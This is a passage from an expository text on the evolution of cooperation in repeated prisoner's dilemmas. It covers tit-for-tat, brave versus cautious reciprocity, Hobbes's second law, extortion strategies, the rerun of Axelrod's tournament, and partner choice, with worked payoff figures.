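| 0 | 1 | no share is enough | 33% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 50% | 20% |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 33% | 17% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 5.6% | 4.8% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.5% | 0.5% |

When w = 0, tit-for-tat is the same as unconditional cooperation, and the cluster condition becomes Hamilton's rule, which here requires assortment of 1/3. With ten rounds, the required assortment falls to 1/21. Travellers from the same village are unlikely to have a third of their roadside dealings with one another, but one in twenty is plausible.

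Axelrod and Hamilton suggested that the first clusters might be families. Relatives could cooperate for the reasons Hamilton had given, and those who kept helping only when their help was returned could later help non-relatives too. Clustering does not help defectors invade, because a defector earns 0 from another defector but could take 3 from a tit-for-tat player.

### The one-third law

These thresholds apply to populations so large that the effects of chance average out. In a small population, a single tit-for-tat player may by luck attract a few imitators, after which selection begins to favour them. Martin Nowak and colleagues (2004), in *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*, worked out when selection makes tit-for-tat more likely to take over the whole population than chance alone would.

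Sigmund (2010), in *The Calculus of Selfishness*, derives their result from a process in which, at each step, a random individual copies another's strategy. More successful individuals are more likely to be copied. If payoffs made no difference, a newcomer's strategy would take over a population of N with probability 1/N, because each individual's strategy would be equally likely to be the one everyone ends up with. Selection favours the newcomer if it raises this probability.

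According to the *one-third law*, cooperating first pays if this new strategy earns more than the old one when a third of the population has adopted it. The law holds when the population is large and payoffs only slightly influence who copies whom.

The figure is one third because a new strategy has to get through the early stages, when it is rare, before it can reach the later ones. Sigmund weights the difference in payoff at each stage in proportion to the number of people who still follow the old strategy. With these weights, the new strategy's average share over all stages is one third. The difference in payoff changes linearly with the share, so its weighted average equals its value when the share is one third.

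When a third of the population plays tit-for-tat, tit-for-tat earns 6 and constant defection earns 1, so selection favours tit-for-tat. The general condition is w > 3c/(b + 2c), and the threshold here is 0.6. A single tit-for-tat player therefore has a better chance of taking over the population than a neutral mutant only if relationships last more than two and a half rounds on average. Once everybody plays tit-for-tat, an average of one and a half rounds is enough to protect it from defectors.

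A favoured strategy can still be unlikely to succeed. Suppose that a payoff of 20 makes someone only 2 percent more likely to be copied than a payoff of 0. In a population of 100, a single tit-for-tat player then has about a 1.2 percent chance of taking over, compared with 1 percent for a strategy with no advantage. Under the law, tit-for-tat can start without a cluster, but it may take many attempts because nearly all such newcomers disappear.

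### Brave and cautious reciprocity

Tit-for-tat combines a disposition to cooperate first with a disposition to reciprocate, so we can't tell from its success alone whether cooperating first is advantageous. The economist Robert Sugden separates the two dispositions in *Reciprocity* (2005), which starts with two academics who have swapped houses while visiting each other's universities. Each would like to throw a party on his last night and leave the other with the cigarette burns and beer stains. If they swapped houses every year, each could base his conduct on how the other had treated his house, but one of them would have to go without a party first.

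In the book's first edition, of 1986, Sugden defined strategies of *brave reciprocity* by two conditions, which FAO's *Co-operation and limited rationality* quotes:

- Against a partner who always defects, the player cooperates in the first round and never again.
- If both partners are brave reciprocators, they cooperate in every round, even if their strategies differ in other ways.

Both conditions assume that nobody makes a mistake. Tit-for-tat satisfies them, as does the harsher strategy of cooperating until the partner defects and then always defecting, but unconditional cooperation fails the first.

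The second condition can hold only if brave reciprocators cooperate in round one, "in advance of any evidence that the other will reciprocate", as FAO puts it. The first condition limits their possible loss from doing so to a single round. Sugden thought of cooperating in that round as a risky investment, with a better return the longer the relationship is likely to last.

A *cautious* reciprocator will not cooperate until his partner has done so. The simplest example is suspicious tit-for-tat, which differs from tit-for-tat only in defecting first. With w = 0.9, each strategy earns the following totals:

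| You play | Partner plays tit-for-tat | Partner plays suspicious tit-for-tat | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 20 | 8.9 | −1 |
| Suspicious tit-for-tat | 11.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Always defect | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Two suspicious players earn 0 because each waits for the other to cooperate first. When a brave player meets a suspicious one, he loses 1 in the first round. In the second, the suspicious player returns his cooperation, but the brave player punishes the earlier defection and gains 3. They continue to take turns cooperating, and the brave player earns (bw − c)/(1 − w²), or about 8.9. A single brave player in a population of suspicious ones earns this much with every partner, while the suspicious players earn nothing from each other.

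The advantage of bravery stays the same as it becomes common. Against another brave player, going first earns 20 and waiting earns 11.1, again a difference of 8.9. So in a population of only reciprocators, the brave ones take over from any starting share if w is above c/b. They don't need to start in a cluster, and they need luck only to survive the first few meetings.

### Hobbes's second law of nature

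Hobbes's reasonable men face this situation. His second law of nature, in chapter 14 of *Leviathan*, requires a man to "be willing, when others are so too" to give up his right to all things, as far as he thinks necessary for peace and his own defence. Hobbes adds that a man has no reason to give up his right if others will not give up theirs, since he would only make himself their prey.

The law requires people to reciprocate but doesn't specify who should begin. A brave reader may take it to mean that he should cooperate until he learns that the other is unwilling, and a cautious one that he should wait until he learns that the other is willing. Hobbes's remarks about the first performer suggest the cautious reading, at least where no sovereign can enforce a covenant. But if everyone follows the law cautiously, they all satisfy it and still get nothing, and the first person to follow it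 bravely would do better than all of them.

This result could fail for two reasons. The first is that the initial loss may be too large. If being exploited costs L instead of 1, tit-for-tat players must make up more than L/(17 + L) of the population to do better than constant defectors. That is half the population when L is 17 and 98 percent when L is 1,000. If the first defection kills a player, cooperating first fails even among suspicious reciprocators, because he dies before they can return his cooperation. Brave reciprocity therefore solves Hobbes's problem for people exchanging goods or favours, but not for people who expect to be murdered.

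The other is the presence of people who never cooperate. In a population of suspicious reciprocators and constant defectors, a lone brave player gains 8.9 from each suspicious partner and loses 1 to each defector. He does better than both types if suspicious reciprocators make up more than about 10 percent of the population, and worse if there are none.

While nobody cooperates first, the share of cautious reciprocators among defectors changes only by drift, as the share of untested returners did in the travellers' trust game. An occasional player who cooperated first put those returners at a disadvantage, but when meetings are repeated, such a player gives cautious reciprocators an advantage. A cautious reciprocator who meets one ends up with 11.1, while a defector ends up with 3. Even a newcomer who cooperates first and fails therefore helps cautious reciprocators spread, which improves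 the next such newcomer's chances.

Sugden reached a similar conclusion with brave players, cautious players and "nasty" players, who always defect. In his version, the cautious player restores cooperation more easily. After defecting in the first round, the cautious player accepts one defection in return, and full cooperation begins in the third round. With the payoffs used here, a cautious player earns 18.3 against a brave partner, who earns 17.9. Brave players can then start to spread once cautious players reach only about 5 percent of the population.

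This requires the two sides to agree on how much punishment the first defection deserves. FAO points out that Sugden had to fit the cautious strategy to whatever punishment the brave players considered sufficient. A cautious stranger who did not know the local custom might stop cooperating too early and set off another round of punishment.

In *Emergence of cooperation, selection of interactions and network formation*, Chavalarias simulated a population in which very few initiators were enough to spread cooperation. Of 1,000 agents, 80 percent were selfish, 19 percent were reciprocators who defected when they first approached a stranger, and 1 percent cooperated with everybody. The agents remembered which partners had cooperated with them and went back to those partners in about 30 percent of the exchanges they started. Because the unconditional cooperators cooperated even with someone who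 had just defected on them, the reciprocators soon remembered them as cooperative partners, returned to them and cooperated. All three types survived, and cooperation became far more common than at the start. The effect depends on agents being able to choose partners they already know, so it disappears if every meeting is random.

### Can cooperation begin without a brave player?

The game theorist Ken Binmore denied that anyone has to cooperate in the first round. FAO describes his counterexample, *tat-for-tit*. A player who follows it defects first, cooperates after any round in which both players made the same move, and defects after any other round. Two such players defect once and then cooperate in every later round, so with w = 0.9 they earn 18 each.

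Binmore is right about the first round, but tat-for-tit only postpones the risk to the second, when each player cooperates with someone who has so far only defected. Against a constant defector, a tat-for-tit player cooperates in every second round and loses 4.7 over the relationship, while a tit-for-tat player loses 1. To spread among defectors, a small cluster of tat-for-tit players would need to have about 21 percent of their meetings with each other, compared with 4.8 percent for tit-for-tat. Someone still has to cooperate first, and a player loses less by doing so once, at the beginning, and then stopping if the other does not reciprocate.

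Binmore also objected that Sugden had considered only a few strategies. Unconditional cooperators can spread by drift in a population of brave reciprocators, because they do equally well there.

### What the players must know

All these results depend on the chance of meeting the same person again, which can be much lower than the chance of making another exchange. Suppose a trader expects to make 1,000 more exchanges, each with someone drawn at random from the people around him. In a village of 100 possible partners who all stay there, the probability that he will meet a given partner again is about 0.91. In a town of 10,000, with the same number of exchanges, it is about 0.09, below the 1/3 that tit-for-tat requires.

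This fits a point that Sugden (2019) draws from David Hume in *Hume’s theory of justice and Vanderschraaf’s Vulnerablity Objection*. Hume thought self-interest was enough to make people respect each other's property in small societies, but that large societies needed government to enforce the rules.

The partners must also not know which meeting is their last. If they did, selection would eliminate cooperation in the last round, then in the round before it, and so on back to the first, just as reasoning does in Kavka's and Hampton's repeated games. People often don't know when they will see someone for the last time, but a traveller who is leaving tomorrow does. In the model, w is also the same whatever the players do, so neither can walk away from a partner who cheats him.

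A tit-for-tat player with one partner only has to remember that partner's last move. But a villager with 100 partners has to remember 100 moves and match each one to the right person. Axelrod and Hamilton noted that simpler organisms can manage without recognizing individuals if they stay with one partner, as a hermit crab does with its sea anemone, or always meet at the same place.

Tit-for-tat players may sometimes fail to recognise a defector who has cheated them, take him for a stranger and cooperate again, which earns him another 3 each time. They can resist him only if w multiplied by the chance of recognising him exceeds c/b. With w = 0.9, they have to recognise him in at least 37 percent of later meetings. If he changes his name or appearance and they recognise him less often than that, he earns more than they do, even though they meet repeatedly.

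## Can opportunists break into a cooperative population?

In a population of tit-for-tat players, a defector earns 3 from each relationship while everyone else earns 20, so defectors can't spread. Unconditional cooperators also earn 20, because nobody in this population defects first and they behave exactly like tit-for-tat players. Tit-for-tat is therefore not an evolutionarily stable strategy, and the share of unconditional cooperators can rise by neutral drift.

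A defector earns 3 per round against an unconditional cooperator, or 30 over the relationship, but only 3 in total against a tit-for-tat player, who stops cooperating after the first round. If unconditional cooperators make up a share z of the population and tit-for-tat players the rest, a rare defector earns 30z + 3(1 − z), or 3 + 27z. This exceeds the 20 that everyone else earns when z is above 17/27, or about 63 percent. Below that share, there are enough tit-for-tat players to make defection unprofitable, which also protects the unconditional cooperators.

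Defectors who start to profit do not always take over. An unconditional cooperator loses 10 to each defector he meets and a tit-for-tat player loses only 1, so the defectors' best victims disappear faster than the players who resist them. Let v be the number of unconditional cooperators per tit-for-tat player, and u the number of defectors per tit-for-tat player. With only these three strategies, the replicator dynamics keep (17 − u − v)v^(1/9) constant, which gives the whole path:

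| Unconditional cooperators when the first defectors appear | Defectors at their peak | Unconditional cooperators afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | they die out at once | 60% |
| 75% | 13% | 45% |
| 90% | 79% | 1% |
| 95% | they take over | 0% |

Defectors take over permanently only if unconditional cooperators start at more than 17/18, or about 94 percent, of the population. If unconditional cooperators start at between 63 and 94 percent, defectors spread for a while and then die out, leaving more tit-for-tat players than before.

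### Why no strategy is safe for good

Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987) showed in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game* that the problem extends beyond tit-for-tat. No pure strategy (one that never randomises) is an ESS if w is high enough.

Any pure strategy S has a twin that differs from it only in some situation that never arises when S plays against itself. S and its twin earn the same whether they play themselves or each other, so S is not an ESS.

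Boyd and Lorberbaum's result goes further, because a twin can also do better than S if a few players of a third kind are present. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Stability Concepts in Evolutionary Games* gives the condition that S would have to meet. Any strategy that does as well as S against S must do no better than S against every other strategy. To see why S can't meet it, imagine an outsider built to exploit the fact that S's responses are fixed:

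- In round one, the outsider makes the opposite move to S.
- S has a fixed response to this in round two. From round three, the outsider cooperates forever with anyone who made the other move in round two, and defects forever against anyone who made S's move.
- The twin plays like S, except that after such an opening it makes the move the outsider rewards and then always defects.

Against the outsider, the twin earns b in every round from the third on, while S earns nothing. The twin may have to give up c in round two to get this, so it does better than S if wb/(1 − w) exceeds c. With b = 3 and c = 1, this holds when w is above 1/4.

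For tit-for-tat, the twin could be tit-for-two-tats, which defects only after two defections in a row, and the outsider could be suspicious tit-for-tat. With w = 0.9, a tit-for-tat player and a suspicious player take turns defecting, and the tit-for-tat player earns 8.9. A tit-for-two-tats player ignores the suspicious player's first defection, cooperates from then on and earns 17. Even a small, steady inflow of suspicious players therefore helps tit-for-two-tats replace tit-for-tat. But almost every round is still cooperative, so a population can lose all its tit-for-tat players without losing cooperation.

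Bendor and Swistak (1997), in *The Evolutionary Stability of Cooperation*, asked how common a strategy must be to resist invasion. They proved that, under a standard evolutionary dynamic, conditional cooperators who retaliate need the smallest share of the population. Less efficient strategies need larger shares, and pure defection needs the largest. With w = 0.9, tit-for-tat needs 5.6 percent of the population to resist defectors, while defectors need 94.4 percent to resist tit-for-tat.

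This preserves much of Axelrod's intuition, but holding one's ground is weaker than being an ESS. It allows other strategies to do equally well, so unconditional cooperators can still drift in.

### Cycles of cooperation and defection

Matthijs van Veelen calls this kind of takeover an *indirect invasion*. A newcomer that could not spread by itself does so after another strategy has drifted in and made that possible. García and van Veelen (2016) proved in *In and out of equilibrium I* that indirect invasions can take a population out of every equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma when the continuation probability is large enough.

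The result also applies to defection, since suspicious tit-for-tat can drift into a population of defectors while nobody cooperates first. Once it exceeds about 10 percent of the population, players who cooperate first can spread.

García and van Veelen (2018), in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, looked for these paths in simulations. Each strategy was a machine with any number of internal states. Each state determined the strategy's current move and, depending on the partner's move, which state came next. Mutations could add or delete a state, change its move, or change which state followed it. The payoffs were those of the donation game used here with 1 added to each, and w was 0.75, so relationships lasted four rounds on average. Populations of 512 and 1,024, with a mutation probability of 1 in 10,000, moved back and forth between cooperation and defection.

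In *Direct reciprocity in structured populations*, van Veelen, García and colleagues (2012) also allowed an unlimited range of strategies and found that defection was substantially more frequent than cooperation over time. Adding a small amount of assortment to repeated meetings shifted the balance towards cooperation.

More complex strategies may also earn less because they require more thinking. Van Veelen and Garcia (2019), in *In and out of equilibrium II*, subtracted a small amount from the payoffs of such strategies and found that constant defection then has an invasion barrier, a minimum share below which no newcomer can spread. Suspicious tit-for-tat has to watch its partner, so it now earns slightly less than constant defection and no longer drifts in freely. The same deduction puts tit-for-tat at a disadvantage against unconditional cooperation, which doesn't have to watch anyone.

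### When players make mistakes

So far players have always done what their strategies prescribe. Suppose one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident. His partner copies the defection in the next round, while he copies his partner's cooperation, and from then on they take turns defecting, as a tit-for-tat player and a suspicious tit-for-tat player would. From the round of the accident, the player who slipped can expect a total payoff of 11.1 and his partner 8.9, instead of 20 each. If 1 percent of moves go wrong and w = 0.9, about 17 percent of relationships contain at least one mistake.

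Mistakes do more damage in very long relationships. A second mistake is equally likely to restore cooperation or to turn the alternation into mutual defection, which only another mistake can end. The pair spends a quarter of its time cooperating, a quarter defecting and half alternating. Each player averages a payoff of 1 per round instead of 2, however rare mistakes are.

Mistakes also cause selection to favour unconditional cooperators, who make a population easy to exploit and would otherwise spread by drift. An unconditional cooperator ignores his partner's accidental defection, so a tit-for-tat partner cooperates again in the next round. The unconditional cooperator can expect a payoff of 17 from that point, while a tit-for-tat player in his place can expect 8.9.

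Several modified strategies can end the retaliation:

- *Generous tit-for-tat* always returns cooperation but forgives each defection with probability q. The alternation ends the first time either player forgives.
- *Contrite tit-for-tat* accepts one retaliation after its own accidental defection and doesn't answer it. Both players cooperate again two rounds after the mistake.
- *Win-stay lose-shift* repeats its last move if that earned 3 or 2, and changes it if that earned 0 or −1. After an accidental defection, both players defect once, and since this earns them 0, both return to cooperation.

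In a game without discounting, where the relationship is so long that only average payoffs matter, a constant defector earns qb per round from a generous player. Generous players earn b − c with each other, so they resist the defector only if q is below 1 − c/b, or 2/3 here. With w = 0.9, the limit is 1 − c/(wb), or 17/27, which is the same 63 percent as before. The figures match because a player who forgives 63 percent of defections is as easy to exploit as a population in which 63 percent of people forgive everything.

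Contrition works only if the player knows he defected by mistake. If he cooperates but his partner mistakes this for a defection and retaliates, he sees the retaliation as unprovoked and retaliates in turn.

Win-stay lose-shift also keeps unconditional cooperators from drifting in. If one of its players accidentally defects against an unconditional cooperator, he earns 3, so he goes on defecting and does better than the cooperator. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund reported the strategy's success in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift* (1993), using simulations with mutation and strategies that cooperate with some probability. But win-stay lose-shift cooperates with a constant defector every other round, so in a long game it can sustain cooperation only if b is more than twice c.

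Win-stay lose-shift also works better when players choose at the same time than when one performs first, as in Hobbes's covenant. According to *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints*, it is evolutionarily stable in simultaneous games if mistakes are rare enough and b/c is large enough. If players take turns and remember only the last round, cooperative strategies can be equilibria only if they randomise, and none is evolutionarily stable. In simulations, players often cooperated less when they took turns, though the difference was smaller than this result might suggest.

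The repairs differ in how easily they can get started among constant defectors, ignoring mistakes and with w = 0.9:

| Strategy | After one accidental defection, two such players | Share needed to spread among defectors |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | alternate until the next mistake | 5.6% |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | cooperate again after one retaliation | 5.6% |
| Generous tit-for-tat (q = 1/3) | alternate until one forgives | 33% |
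| Win-stay lose-shift | cooperate again after one round of mutual defection | 56% |

Generous tit-for-tat and win-stay lose-shift maintain cooperation well but lose too much to defectors to establish it easily. A population may therefore need ordinary tit-for-tat to start cooperating and a more forgiving strategy later.

Mistakes also weaken the case that no ESS exists. The twin in that argument differs from S only in situations that never arise without mistakes, but with mistakes every situation arises occasionally. *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* (Boyd 1989) showed that a pure strategy can then be evolutionarily stable if it is the best response to itself after every possible sequence of moves. Tit-for-tat fails this test because a player facing it does better to forgive an accidental defection than to retaliate. Contrite tit-for-tat passes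 with the payoffs used here, but so does constant defection.

### Extortion and generosity

In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered a subtler kind of opportunist. Stewart and Plotkin (2014) explain in *Small games and long memories promote cooperation* that a player can choose a strategy that fixes a linear relationship between his own long-run payoff and his partner's. An *extortion* strategy uses this relationship to guarantee him the larger share of whatever the two gain.

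A simple example works in the undiscounted donation game. The extortioner cooperates two times in three after his partner has cooperated, and never after his partner has defected. If the partner cooperates in a fraction y of rounds, the extortioner cooperates in 2y/3. Then:

- the extortioner earns 3y − 2y/3 = 7y/3 per round
- the partner earns 3(2y/3) − y = y per round

The extortioner always earns 7/3 times as much as his partner. The partner can punish him only by cooperating less, which lowers both payoffs. If the partner cares only about his own payoff, his best response is to cooperate every time, which earns him 1 and the extortioner 2.33.

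Extortion works much less well in a population. When two extortioners meet, each responds by cooperating less often than the other did, until both stop and earn nothing. An extortioner who meets a generous tit-for-tat player with q = 1/3 earns 1.4 and his partner earns 0.6, but two generous players earn 2 each. A single extortioner among generous players therefore earns more than each partner he meets, but he earns more than their average only if the whole population has at most three members.

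Extortioners can even help cooperation to begin. In a population of constant defectors, they earn as much in the long run as the defectors do, so they can drift in. Once extortioners are common, a rare unconditional cooperator earns 1 per round against them, while they earn 0 against each other. García and van Veelen likewise describe extortion strategies as possible catalysts of cooperation but never a stable outcome.

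Generous tit-for-tat is nearly the reverse of the extortioner. If its partner sometimes defects, both earn less than 2, and with q = 1/3 the generous player's shortfall is 7/3 times the partner's. The generous player never earns more than its partner, but the partner does best by always cooperating, and two generous players soon recover from a mistake. In a large population, players with a common strategy mostly meet each other, so what they earn together matters more than whether they beat their partners. Stewart and Plotkin found that such generous strategies last in all but the smallest populations.

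Knight, Harper and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Reinforces Cooperation with the Emergence of Self-Recognition Mechanisms*, tested 164 strategies in pairs, in populations of 2 to 14. In a population of two, an extortion strategy was among the top 16, with an average 59 percent chance of taking over, compared with 50 percent for a neutral strategy. Such strategies were not particularly effective in larger populations, where the best invaders generally didn't defect first but did retaliate. The strategies that best resisted invasion did so partly by refusing to cooperate with most strangers. They opened with a fixed sequence of moves, such as two cooperations and a defection, and cooperated mainly with partners who did the same.

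### Axelrod's second tournament, run again

Tit-for-tat's reputation rests largely on Axelrod's tournaments, and he ran the second one only once. His final tournament code is lost, but the entrants' Fortran programs survive. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (2025) reports how Knight, Campbell and colleagues got 63 of these programs running on modern computers and repeated the tournament 25,000 times. Each pair of programs played five matches, lasting 63, 77, 151, 156 and 308 rounds. Axelrod had listed only four of these lengths, so the researchers inferred the fifth from his average match length.

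Tit-for-tat won 63 percent of the tournaments. A program by Otto Borufsen, which had originally come third, won 31 percent. It behaves much like tit-for-tat but is designed to break out of mutual defection and alternating retaliation. Every 25 rounds, it also checks whether its partner seems random or hostile. Tit-for-tat was therefore the most likely winner of Axelrod's tournament, though chance could have produced another.

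Danny Champion's program fell from second place to twelfth. Knight and colleagues found that it did not reset its count of the partner's cooperative moves between matches, and they corrected the error. They could not tell whether the error had affected the original result.

The field of entries favoured tit-for-tat. Entrants knew that it had won the first tournament, and many wrote programs to resemble it or get on with it. On average, the programs cooperated in 75 percent of moves. Knight and colleagues worked out what would have happened if Axelrod had received up to four more entries from a modern collection of 209. Tit-for-tat won 85 percent of the tournaments with one addition, 72 percent with two, 61 percent with three and 75 percent with four.

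When all 209 entered, it dropped out of the top 16. Computer-trained programs took most of the leading places, and the best of the originals, Borufsen's, came sixteenth. In a smaller extension with strategies from Stewart and Plotkin's earlier tournament, generous strategies came first and third, and tit-for-tat came fourth. Strategies inspired by Press and Dyson's work were spread across the ranking.

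Mistakes also hurt tit-for-tat. When 1 percent of moves went wrong, average cooperation among the original entrants fell to 65 percent, and Borufsen's program finished tenth, ahead of tit-for-tat. Knight and colleagues point out that this test isn't entirely fair to the entrants, who might have written more forgiving programs if they had expected mistakes.

### Why experimentation can protect cooperation

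In an evolving population, unlike a tournament with a fixed list of programs, the rate at which new strategies appear affects which ones last. Iliopoulos, Hintze and Adami (2010) found in *Critical Dynamics in the Evolution of Stochastic Strategies* that changing the mutation rate could switch the outcome between cooperation and defection. Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak (2023) explained in *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* how frequent mutation can favour cooperation.

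They simulated populations, often of 100 players, in the undiscounted donation game. A strategy consisted of two probabilities, those of cooperating after the partner had cooperated and after the partner had defected. Whenever a player revised his strategy, he adopted a random one with probability u. Otherwise he compared himself with a random member of the population and was more likely to copy that player if that player was doing better. Each simulation ran for at least a billion updates.

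When mutations were very rare, there was little cooperation if c was more than half of b. With u between 1 and 3 percent, cooperation was common even when c was that high. When mutations were too frequent, cooperation broke down again, because many players were choosing at random and constant defection did best among them.

A version with only constant defection, unconditional cooperation and generous tit-for-tat shows that drift towards unconditional cooperators undermines cooperation when mutations are rare. With c/b = 0.7 and q = 0.1, about 90 percent of moves were cooperative when the mutation rate u was between roughly 2.5 and 6 percent, but nearly everyone defected nearly all the time when u was below about 0.4 percent. When Tkadlec and colleagues replaced unconditional cooperation with a second copy of constant defection, cooperation was high at all sufficiently low mutation rates.

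Frequent mutation stops this drift by keeping a few defectors in the population. With the payoffs used here and w = 0.9, an unconditional cooperator loses 9 more than a tit-for-tat player to each defector he meets. If 1 percent of the population always defect, his average payoff per relationship is 0.09 lower than a tit-for-tat player's. That difference is small compared with 20, but it means selection steadily favors tit-for-tat, where before it favored neither. Mutation also keeps introducing conditional cooperators into a population of defectors, and occasionally enough of them appear together to spread.

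### What counts as resisting opportunists?

In long relationships without mistakes, no pure strategy is resistant in the strict sense that nothing can ever displace it. This includes constant defection, so the lack of an ESS is no reason to expect defection in particular. With mistakes, some cooperative strategies are stable, but so is constant defection.

Stewart and Plotkin use a looser standard. They call a cooperative strategy robust if selection never favours a newcomer that fails to sustain cooperation, though other cooperative strategies may still replace it. They found that robust strategies always exist if the population is large enough, and that longer memories make them more common when groups are small. But a population can still drift from a robust strategy to one that is not, as happens when unconditional cooperators replace tit-for-tat.

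It may be enough for cooperation to last a long time. Suppose one newcomer in 10,000 in a tit-for-tat population is an unconditional cooperator. About once in 9,400 generations, unconditional cooperators will reach 94 percent of the population by drift alone, and defectors can then take over. Population size does not affect this rate, because a larger population produces more such newcomers but gives each a smaller chance of spreading that far. In a population of defectors, suspicious tit-for-tat needs to reach only 10 percent before someone who cooperates first can spread. If suspicious tit-for-tat arises equally often, it will reach that level about once in 1,000 generations.

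On these figures, cooperation should last longer than defection, but van Veelen and colleagues found the opposite with an unlimited range of strategies. One reason may be that the relevant newcomers do not arise equally often. In simulations like García and van Veelen's, a single mutation can turn tit-for-tat into unconditional cooperation by changing the move in its punishing state, which has no effect on play while everyone cooperates. The simplest constant defector has only one state and needs at least two mutations to become suspicious tit-for-tat, which can reciprocate.

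Hilbe, Chatterjee and Nowak (2018) note in *Partners and rivals in direct reciprocity* that how much cooperation we see over time also depends on how quickly it returns. If the stakes are goods or favours, a population in which defectors rise to 13 percent and then die out has resisted them well, since most members keep cooperating throughout. But if being exploited means being killed, as Hobbes's first performer feared, the cooperators may not survive even a short outbreak of defection.

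## What changes when people can refuse or leave a partner?

In the repeated games described so far, only chance ends a partnership, so a tit-for-tat player who meets a constant defector is stuck with him for ten rounds on average. But real traders can turn a stranger away or stop dealing with him. This helps cooperators, who can avoid defectors, but it also helps opportunists, who can exploit one partner and move on to the next before anyone retaliates.

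Being able to refuse or leave a partner helps with only part of Hobbes's problem, because a stranger can still rob a traveller who refuses to trade with him.

### Who chooses to play?

In the early 1990s, the political scientist John Orbell and the psychologist Robyn Dawes argued that the freedom to refuse gives cooperators an advantage even when strangers meet only once. People who know nothing about a stranger tend to guess his intentions from their own. Cooperators therefore expect cooperation and are willing to play, while defectors expect defection and stay away. Since a game takes place only if both players agree, cooperators play more games, and mostly with each other.

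The donation game shows how much more willing to play cooperators must be to do better than defectors. Suppose refusing is worth 0, cooperators agree to play with probability 0.9, and defectors agree with probability 0.3. If half the population cooperates, a cooperator earns 0.68 per meeting on average and a defector 0.41. In general, when cooperators are a share x of the population, they do better if they agree to play more than 1 + 1/(2x) times as often as defectors. They must agree more than twice as often when half the population cooperates, but more than six times as often when only 10 percent does, so this mechanism is better at maintaining cooperation than at starting it.

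It also relies on defectors mistakenly turning down games because they assume others are like themselves. In this game a defector gains whenever he plays a cooperator and loses nothing otherwise, so he should always agree to play. A defector who agreed as readily as the cooperators do would earn 1.2 per meeting, more than anyone else. Selection should therefore favour defectors who don't make this mistake, and as these defectors spread, the cooperators' advantage would disappear.

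### Leaving instead of retaliating

Viktor Vanberg and Roger Congleton asked in *Rationality, morality, and exit* (1992) whether a moral person could prosper among less moral ones. They simulated repeated prisoner's dilemmas in which players could end a relationship. Their "prudently moral" player, who never defects but leaves anyone who defects on him, did well against a range of other strategies. Because he can leave, he avoids repeated exploitation without ever doing what he objects to in others, whereas a tit-for-tat player has to answer defection with defection.

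Leaving also yields a higher payoff than retaliating if cooperators are reasonably common. Suppose w = 0.9 is now the chance that a player himself continues to another round, that partners stay together for as long as both want, and that anyone who leaves finds a new partner at once. If half the available partners are cooperators who leave defectors and half always defect, a cooperator of this kind can expect a total of 17.3, while a tit-for-tat player who had to stay with his first partner would expect 9.5. If only one available partner in ten cooperates, the totals are 5.8 and 1.1. Leaving is worse only when fewer than one in 21 cooperates, because the player will then probably lose another 1 with each new partner.

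In *Repeated games with partner choice*, Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues (2025) compared two cooperative strategies that differ only in whether they punish defection by leaving or by staying and defecting. They proved that staying and defecting does better only when players who always defect are already so common that they are driving out both strategies.

### How trust can spread from neighbours to strangers

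Neither argument explains how people who know nothing about a stranger could learn when to trust him. Macy and Skvoretz (1998), in *The Evolution of Trust and Cooperation Between Strangers*, point out that earlier researchers had not shown how strategies like Orbell and Dawes's could evolve from a random start or recover from an invasion by opportunists who feign trustworthiness.

Macy and Skvoretz simulated agents who can play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with a neighbour or a stranger, or refuse to play. An agent can judge a partner by *projection*, assuming that the partner shares the agent's own intentions, or by *detection*, reading outward signs of the partner's character. These signs have no meaning at the start. Macy (1998) explains in *Social Order in Artificial Worlds* that cooperation required agents to develop a shared understanding of them.

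The strategies evolved through a genetic algorithm, a program that imitates inheritance. *From Factors to Actors* (2001), a review that Macy wrote with Robert Willer, describes the steps:

- Each strategy is a string of symbols, often zeros and ones, and each part of the string contains an instruction.
- The more an agent earns by following its instructions, the more likely its string is to reproduce.
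- Two successful strings can combine, so a new strategy may inherit a useful instruction from each parent.
- Occasional copying errors introduce instructions that neither parent had.

Under this process, effective rules for trusting strangers first emerged among neighbours and then spread to outsiders through "weak ties", the occasional contacts between communities. It makes sense that they began locally, because agents have to agree on what a sign means before anyone benefits, and that is easier in a small group. Agents benefit from trusting people who show the sign only if those people are trustworthy, and from being trustworthy only if others trust the sign. If each agent started with one of two readings at random, five neighbours would all agree one time in 16, but 20 would all agree about one time in 500,000. Once a community has settled on a reading, its members do well, and outsiders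 who deal with them can benefit by adopting it.

The outcome depended on how much agents interacted within their own community and on the payoff for refusing to play. In the donation game, nobody would play if refusing were worth more than the 2 from mutual cooperation. If refusing were worth less than −1, the payoff for being exploited, even a cooperator facing a defector would rather play. Khodarinova and Webb, in *Putting the Prisoner's Dilemma in Context*, similarly found that the option to end a relationship helped cooperation only if the payoff for living alone was neither too high nor too low.

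The system of signs also broke down easily, according to *From Factors to Actors*, even under unrealistically generous assumptions about how culture spreads. It was much more robust in a population with many small communities. Macy and Skvoretz were testing the sociologist Max Weber's idea that membership of Protestant sects helped traders in colonial America trust strangers. Their simulations suggest that the need for such signs was not enough to produce them, and that the small communities of the time may have been essential. *Evolution of cooperation in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (Janssen, 2008) later found more robust cooperation in a similar model where agents displayed several symbols and learned which mattered. Both models depend on signs that opportunists can't copy too easily.

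### Does moving around increase trust?

If people learn to trust strangers in their own neighbourhoods, how often they move should matter. In *Trust, cooperation, and market formation in the U.S. and Japan*, Macy and Sato (2002) applied this idea to a puzzle from the psychologist Toshio Yamagishi's research. Americans trust strangers more than Japanese people do, even though many consider Japan's culture more collectivist.

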